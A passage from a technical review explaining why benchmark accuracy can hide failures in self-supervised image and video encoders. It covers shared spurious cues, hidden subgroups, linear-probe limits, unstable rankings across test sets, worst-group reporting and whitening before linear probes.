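Varied training did not solve the problem of new fakes. On the 2024 set, the best of the 20 encoders had an error rate of 40.2%, and most performed close to chance. Ali and colleagues trained each classifier only once, and all the fakes in the training data were from 2019 or earlier. Training on newer fakes and on damaged recordings might produce much better detectors from the same encoders.

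## Why benchmark scores miss these failures

An accurate benchmark score can still miss a serious failure. There are several possible reasons, some with much better evidence than others. In the table, "measured" means an experiment has shown the effect in at least one system, and "inferred" means the effect follows from how people train and use encoders, but nobody has established its size.

| Candidate reason | Evidence |
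|---|---|
| The test data contain the same misleading cues as the training data | Measured in particular datasets |
| The average hides a subgroup with poor results | Measured in particular datasets |
| A probe uses only the information that its labels reward | Measured for images and sound |
| Developers choose between models by the same few scores | Inferred |
| Systems built on a frozen encoder inherit its flaws | Inferred |

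A model can inherit a failure from the model it was built on. BIFOLD, for example, traces PubMedCLIP's sensitivity to printed text back to CLIP. Inheritance explains why a failure spreads, but not why benchmarks miss it. This explanation is also an interpretation of a few cases, and it doesn't show how many systems in use share the flaw.

### Shared cues and hidden subgroups

Training and test data often share an origin, as with the horse photographs and their source tags, so a misleading cue can work equally well in both. For years, researchers trained video models on the Kinetics-400 collection and tested them on UCF-101 and HMDB-51. Thoker, Doughty and colleagues point out in *How Severe is Benchmark-Sensitivity in Video Self-Supervised Learning?* (2022) that all three come from YouTube, mostly show one well-placed person filmed by a single camera, and share many actions. Kotar, Ilharco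 and colleagues warned in *Contrasting Contrastive Self-Supervised Representation Learning Pipelines* (2021) that similarities between the usual training and test images might make performance estimates too optimistic.

Even when a test includes cases without the misleading cue, there may be too few of them to affect the score. Suppose a classifier is right in 92% of ordinary cases, which make up 95% of the test, and in 40% of the rest. Its accuracy is

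0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 40% = 89.4%.

If 95% of a benchmark's cases are ordinary, a model that is right on 93% of them and only 25% of the unusual cases scores 89.6%. It ranks above any model with a lower overall score, including one that handles the unusual cases better. Similarly, the overall false positive rate of the COVID classifier built on PubMedCLIP did not show that the rate was much higher on images from one source.

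These proportions are realistic. Waterbirds is a set of pictures for testing whether a classifier can tell water birds from land birds without relying on the background. Only 240 of its 4,795 training pictures (5%) show a bird against the unexpected background, and only 56 of those show a water bird on land.

### Information that a probe has no reason to use

A linear probe can give no weight to features that don't help separate the classes, so DINOv3's ImageNet score could keep rising while its patch features got worse. A probe can also miss information because it reads only part of the model's output, as when a single summary of a clip left out overlapping sounds.

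Chen, Marks and Cheng (2024) measured how well ImageNet accuracy predicts other visual abilities in *Probing the Mid-level Vision Capabilities of Self-Supervised Learning*. They froze 22 self-supervised encoders, all trained on ImageNet photographs, and tested them on eight tasks that don't require naming anything. The tasks included separating objects from the background, estimating distances and which way each surface faces, and finding the same point in two photographs taken from different positions.

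A straight-line fit to ImageNet accuracy accounted for 70% of the variation in how well encoders separated objects from the background (*R*² = 0.70), so ImageNet accuracy was a fairly good guide to performance on that task. The relationship was much weaker for estimating the direction of surfaces in indoor scenes.

Encoders with nearly equal ImageNet scores can differ greatly on other tasks. The ResNet-50 versions of MoCo v3 and DINO score within about one percentage point of each other on ImageNet, but DINO correctly matched 26.6% of points between two views of a room, while MoCo v3 matched 15.2%. MaskFeat, which predicts the directions of edges in hidden patches instead of their pixels, matched 27.9%. It was also the best at judging surfaces in indoor scenes, despite a modest ImageNet score. MAE, another masked-prediction encoder with the same network design, did poorly on most of the eight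 tasks.

Chen and colleagues compared contrastive methods that had improved ImageNet accuracy by more than 10%. The methods with higher accuracy tended to be worse at estimating distances and the directions that surfaces face, but anyone who judged them by ImageNet alone would have seen steady improvement. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since DINOv2, which learned from a larger collection of images, did best on both kinds of task.

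The method testers use to read an encoder's features also affects how well ImageNet scores seem to predict performance on a task. *Probing the Mid-level Vision Capabilities of Self-Supervised Learning* tested how well encoders separate objects from the background, using a small nonlinear network on top of the frozen features, and found an *R*² of 0.70 with ImageNet scores. Its supplement repeats the experiments with a linear probe, which gave 0.57, and with a method that needs no further training, which gave 0.46. The order of the encoders changed little with the linear probe, so the finding doesn't depend on one choice of readout.

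### Choosing models on the test images

The labels of ImageNet's test images are not public, so developers report accuracy on the validation images, which they can also check while adjusting a model. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, argue that this can tune models to those images. They note that more than a hundred self-supervised methods appeared within two years, and that most of the recent ones improved on their predecessor by about one point. If many teams try many settings and publish their best results, part of the improvement will be due to luck.

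Ozbulak and colleagues don't measure how large this part is, but a rough calculation gives an upper limit. For an encoder whose true accuracy is 75%, the score on a random set of 50,000 images has a standard deviation of

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 50,000) = 0.19 percentage points.

If a team tested 20 equally good versions and their errors were independent, the best would score about 0.36 points too high on average. The real effect is smaller because the versions are tested on the same images and make many of the same mistakes. Luck of this size could change whether DINO (75.1%) or SwAV (75.0%) comes first, but it can't produce a lead of several points.

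The study's own results also suggest that over-tuning is a minor problem. The researchers used ImageNet's training images to train a linear classifier on each of 12 released ResNet-50 encoders, then tested the classifiers on ImageNet v2, a set of 10,000 newer photographs collected by the original procedure. Every encoder lost between 13.0 and 14.7 points, and the leading ones lost about as much as the others. If developers had tuned the leaders to the validation images, the leaders would probably have lost more. However, ImageNet v2 contains the same kind of photograph as ImageNet, so developers may still have come to prefer methods that suit such photographs.

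### Rankings that change with the test

The researchers also tested the 12 encoders on three sets of pictures that look different from ImageNet's photographs. One contains cartoons, origami and other renditions of objects, another contains black-and-white sketches, and the third, ImageNet-A, contains natural photographs that an earlier ResNet-50 had misclassified. The table shows accuracy for eight of the encoders.

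| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet v2 | Renditions | Sketches | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1 | 61.4 | 18.9 | 19.2 | 2.3 |
| SwAV | 75.0 | 61.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 2.4 |
| MoCo | 74.4 | 61.1 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| Barlow Twins | 73.2 | 59.6 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 1.5 |
| BYOL | 73.1 | 59.7 | 20.6 | 21.4 | 1.6 |
| OBoW | 72.8 | 59.8 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 3.3 |
| DeepCluster | 70.0 | 56.7 | 19.0 | 19.6 | 1.4 |
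| SimCLR | 67.5 | 52.8 | 15.1 | 15.2 | 1.1 |

DINO ranked first on ImageNet but seventh on renditions and eighth on sketches, while MoCo ranked third on ImageNet and first on the other two. DeepCluster scored five points below DINO on ImageNet but matched it on renditions and sketches. ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNet v2, but about 0.6 with accuracy on each of the three unusual sets.

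With only 12 encoders and a measured correlation of 0.6, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.87. The ImageNet-A results are hard to interpret. The photographs were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, and all the encoders in the study are ResNet-50s, so low scores were to be expected. The title's comparison with a lottery is only partly apt, because DINO and SwAV fell on both renditions and sketches, which points to a systematic weakness rather than bad luck.

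Combining all the tests into one number doesn't settle which encoder is best. Ozbulak and colleagues tried an average weighted by the number of images, and also the geometric mean,

*G* = (*A*₁ × *A*₂ × … × *A*ₖ)^(1/*k*),

where each *A* is the accuracy on one of *k* tests. MoCo came first on the weighted average and OBoW seventh. On the geometric mean, OBoW came first, mainly because of its result on ImageNet-A. Scoring 3.3% there instead of MoCo's 1.8% raises the geometric mean by about 13%, although both encoders fail on almost every picture.

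Marks and colleagues scored 26 encoders on ImageNet in five ways: k-NN, a linear probe, and fine-tuning with all, 10% or 1% of the labels. They checked how well each score predicted the encoders' ranking on other datasets. When the new dataset had different categories but still consisted of photographs, the k-NN rankings on ImageNet and the new dataset had a correlation of 0.96. ImageNet rankings predicted the new rankings less well when the style of the pictures changed.

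Fine-tuning on all the labels was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.62 with k-NN rankings on new categories. It was worse than fine-tuning on 10% of the labels even at predicting how encoders would rank after fine-tuning on another dataset. One possible reason is that the other datasets are smaller than ImageNet, so fine-tuning on them is more like fine-tuning on a tenth of ImageNet.

A benchmark can predict how encoders will rank on another dataset without predicting how accurate they will be. On a set of bird species, the encoders ranked in nearly the same order as on ImageNet but were much less accurate. A developer could therefore use ImageNet to choose the best of several encoders for identifying birds and still get one that isn't good enough.

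In early video results, a method's rank on one test did little to predict its rank on another. Thoker and colleagues ran over 500 experiments on seven datasets with nine self-supervised methods, all pretrained on Kinetics-400 with the same network design. After fine-tuning, VideoMoCo came second to last on the usual test, UCF-101, with 84.9%. It came first on EPIC-Kitchens, which contains videos filmed from the cook's point of view, with 43.6%. GDT led on UCF-101 with 91.3% but scored only 37.3% on EPIC-Kitchens. Across the nine methods, the rank correlation between the two tests is about 0.27.

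*SEVERE++* (Thoker, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to more than 1,100 experiments, including newer methods that train video transformers by hiding parts of a video. For the seven methods of this kind that don't use text, the same rank correlation is about 0.67. Seven methods are too few for a precise estimate, but the standard test has become more informative for this group. It remains a poor guide for models trained on videos and captions. Thoker and colleagues found that these models did well on tests similar to Kinetics-400 but often did worse than the video-only transformers on tests where the order of movements matters.

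### Are supervised encoders better?

These studies also compare self-supervised encoders with supervised ones, and which kind does better has changed over time. Kotar and colleagues trained small task networks on top of frozen ResNet-50 encoders in 735 experiments. On 17 of their 20 tasks, the best self-supervised encoder beat the one trained on ImageNet's labels. The three exceptions were two versions of ImageNet classification and a test on pet breeds, which is similar to ImageNet. But the comparison gives self-supervision an advantage, because for each task it picks the best of many self-supervised encoders after seeing the results and compares it with a single supervised one.

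*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) compared a wider range of vision networks in more than 1,500 training runs. Supervised networks were the best overall, mainly because many of them had trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection than the one most self-supervised encoders had used. With similar amounts of training data, self-supervised encoders did better at classification and at finding matching images, but supervised ones kept a clear lead in detecting and outlining objects. The study didn't include DINOv2 or DINOv3, so it doesn't show how the best current encoders compare.

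This study is also the strongest evidence that benchmark scores do predict performance elsewhere. The rank correlation between pairs of tasks was typically above 0.8. This is higher than in the study of 12 ResNet-50s, perhaps partly because the networks differed much more in design, size and training data. When some networks are much better than others, almost any test will rank them roughly correctly. It is harder to choose between similar encoders, which is what small differences in ImageNet scores are meant to help with.

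The correlation between classification and image retrieval was an exception, at only 0.49. It rose to 0.8 when Goldblum and colleagues left out MAE and a network trained to estimate depth. The general trend is therefore strong, but it doesn't help someone who chooses one of the exceptions. Goldblum and colleagues also found that self-supervised training usually made a classifier's confidence a less accurate guide to whether its answers were right, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

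For video, the results of the 2025 comparison reverse depending on the scoring procedure. In the 2022 study, supervised training on Kinetics-400 was ahead on both the most and least familiar tests. The table shows the 2025 results for transformers trained on the same videos, with the range for the seven self-supervised methods that don't use text. Gym-99 contains gymnastics moves, and Something-Something v2 contains everyday actions with objects.

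| Test | Supervised, fine-tuned | Self-supervised, fine-tuned | Supervised, linear probe | Self-supervised, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 93.6 | 93.3–96.0 | 92.4 | 49.1–80.7 |
| Gym-99 | 76.5 | 82.5–90.7 | 42.0 | 22.7–30.1 |
| Something-Something v2 | 59.5 | 68.0–71.1 | 24.8 | 12.2–21.7 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 56.9 | 60.2–63.5 | 37.5 | 29.7–34.2 |

After fine-tuning, all seven self-supervised methods beat supervised training on three of the four tests, and six of the seven beat it on the fourth, UCF-101. With a linear probe, which trains only a simple classifier on the frozen features, all seven did worse than supervised training on every test. Thoker and colleagues suggest that filling in hidden parts of a video is so different from recognising actions that the frozen features don't suit such a classifier.

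The comparison also depends on the amount of labelled data. With only 1,000 labelled videos for fine-tuning, the supervised encoder was among the best on UCF-101 and on another test whose actions resemble those in Kinetics-400. A claim that one kind of training is better therefore needs to specify the task, the amount of labelled data and whether the encoder stays frozen.

Network design can also distort such comparisons. Marks and colleagues found that DINO and MoCo v3 gained more from fine-tuning when they used a transformer instead of a ResNet. Most masked-prediction encoders are transformers, so the network probably explains some of the gap between their linear-probe and fine-tuned scores, which researchers had attributed to the training task.

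### Reporting the worst group

The simplest remedy for a misleading average is to report each subgroup's accuracy separately. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these figures, and equal-group accuracy is their unweighted mean. In the earlier example, the first classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 40% and an equal-group accuracy of 66%. The competitor scores 25% and 59%, so both measures rank the first classifier higher, while the ordinary average ranks it lower.

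Measuring accuracy by group requires someone to define and label the groups, and each group must be large enough to measure. In one split of Waterbirds, the validation set has only 13 pictures of water birds on land, so a single picture changes that group's accuracy by 7.7 points. A developer who chose among many models by this score would be choosing largely by luck. ImageNet's validation images have a milder form of the same problem.

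A related proposal is to build tests in which a known cue no longer predicts the answer. If the background matches the type of bird in 90% of the training pictures, a classifier that looks only at the background is right on 90% of similar pictures. On a test where the background matches half the time, its accuracy drops to 50%, while a classifier that looks at the bird keeps its accuracy. The experiments that pasted the same logo onto every truck and chose the compression settings of labelled photographs independently of their class used the same principle.

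Such a test can show which cue a classifier depends on, but only if somebody already suspects it. Broader collections of tests, such as the video tests that Thoker and colleagues selected from their experiments, can reveal failures nobody predicted. But they don't show the cause, because the datasets differ in many ways at once.

Using several kinds of probe, as in the tests on overlapping sounds, helps show whether an encoder lacks information or holds it in a form that is hard to extract. If developers will fine-tune the encoder, the results of Marks and colleagues suggest also reporting a score after fine-tuning on 10% of the labels.

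### Whitening before the probe

A probe can rely on a misleading cue even when the encoder also represents the right one. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this problem to how probes are trained, and proposes a correction that doesn't require knowing what the misleading cue is.

Representations vary more in some directions than in others. Let *λ*ₖ be the variance along direction *k*, and let *u*ₖ be a vector of length 1 that points in that direction. The directions are the ones along which the variation is uncorrelated. Whitening replaces a representation *x*, after subtracting the average, with the coordinates

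*z*ₖ = (*u*ₖ · *x*) / √*λ*ₖ.

Every direction then has a variance of 1.

The usual training of a linear probe adds a penalty to its classification error, *τ* times the sum of the squared weights, where *τ* is a constant. Let *v*ₖ be how much the probe's score changes when a representation moves by one standard deviation along direction *k*. The penalty is then

*τ* Σ *v*ₖ² / *λ*ₖ.

The probe therefore incurs a smaller penalty for using a direction with a large variance. Suppose the background varies along a direction with a variance of 25, and the shape of the bird along one with a variance of 1. To change its score by 1 for each standard deviation, the probe needs a weight of 0.2 for the background but 1 for the shape. The squared weights are 0.04 and 1, so the penalty for using the shape is 25 times as large. After whitening, the two penalties are equal. Even without a penalty, gradient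 training similarly favours high-variance directions when the probe can separate the classes perfectly, because it then tends towards the smallest weights that separate them by a given margin.

Balestriero and LeCun made a related argument for training LeJEPA to spread its representations evenly. Whitening instead evens out the variances after training, and only for the probe.

Holstege and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with one reliable cue, one misleading cue and many numbers of pure noise. The misleading cue matched the right answer 90% of the time in training and 50% in the test, and it was five times as large as the reliable one. With 1,000 training examples and fewer than 1,000 noise numbers, whitening gave almost perfect accuracy. The ordinary probe got worse as the researchers added noise numbers, because it could use them to memorise the examples where the misleading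 cue was wrong.

They also derived a formula for the probe's weights after whitening, for very large datasets with more noise numbers than examples. With their experiment's settings, the formula gives the reliable cue an influence of about 0.97 and the misleading cue about 0.02.

Whitening can also amplify noise, because dividing by a very small standard deviation makes a meaningless direction look as important as any other. This risk is greatest when the number of features is close to the number of training examples. The researchers therefore adjust the estimated variances before dividing by them.

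On real data, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for each image task, froze it and trained a new probe on its representations. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points compared with no preparation. It also helped on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue is gender. Equal-group accuracy rose on both, so the gains for the worst group didn't come from large losses in other groups. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the difference was not statistically significant.

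Researchers often prepare a representation for probing by standardising it, which means dividing each number by its own standard deviation. This leaves the correlations between numbers in place. Marks and colleagues found that a step of this kind greatly raised average accuracy for some encoders. On Waterbirds, however, standardising gave worst-group accuracy 23.6 points lower than whitening and about ten points lower than no preparation. The two studies used different encoders and data, but their results suggest that a step that improves average accuracy can harm the smallest groups.

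Whitening helps only if the misleading cue varies more than the reliable one. Holstege and colleagues suggest that this may not hold for MultiNLI, where the misleading cue is the presence of words such as "not". They also added whitening to existing methods for reducing reliance on misleading cues. This improved two of the three methods they tried on Waterbirds, but mostly made no significant difference on the other datasets, and it lowered one method's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points.

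Whitening fixes the classifier but doesn't change the encoder. Any weighted sum of the whitened outputs is also a weighted sum of the original ones, so whitening adds no information and only changes which classifier training is likely to find. It can't recover a feature that contrastive training suppressed, and every new classifier built on the encoder also needs whitened inputs.

The evidence for self-supervised encoders is also indirect. Holstege and colleagues repeated the image tests with a DINO transformer, but they first fine-tuned it on each task's labels. They got similar results, except that standardising did about as well as whitening on CelebA. Testing the released DINO encoder without fine-tuning would show whether whitening helps with representations learned through self-supervision alone.
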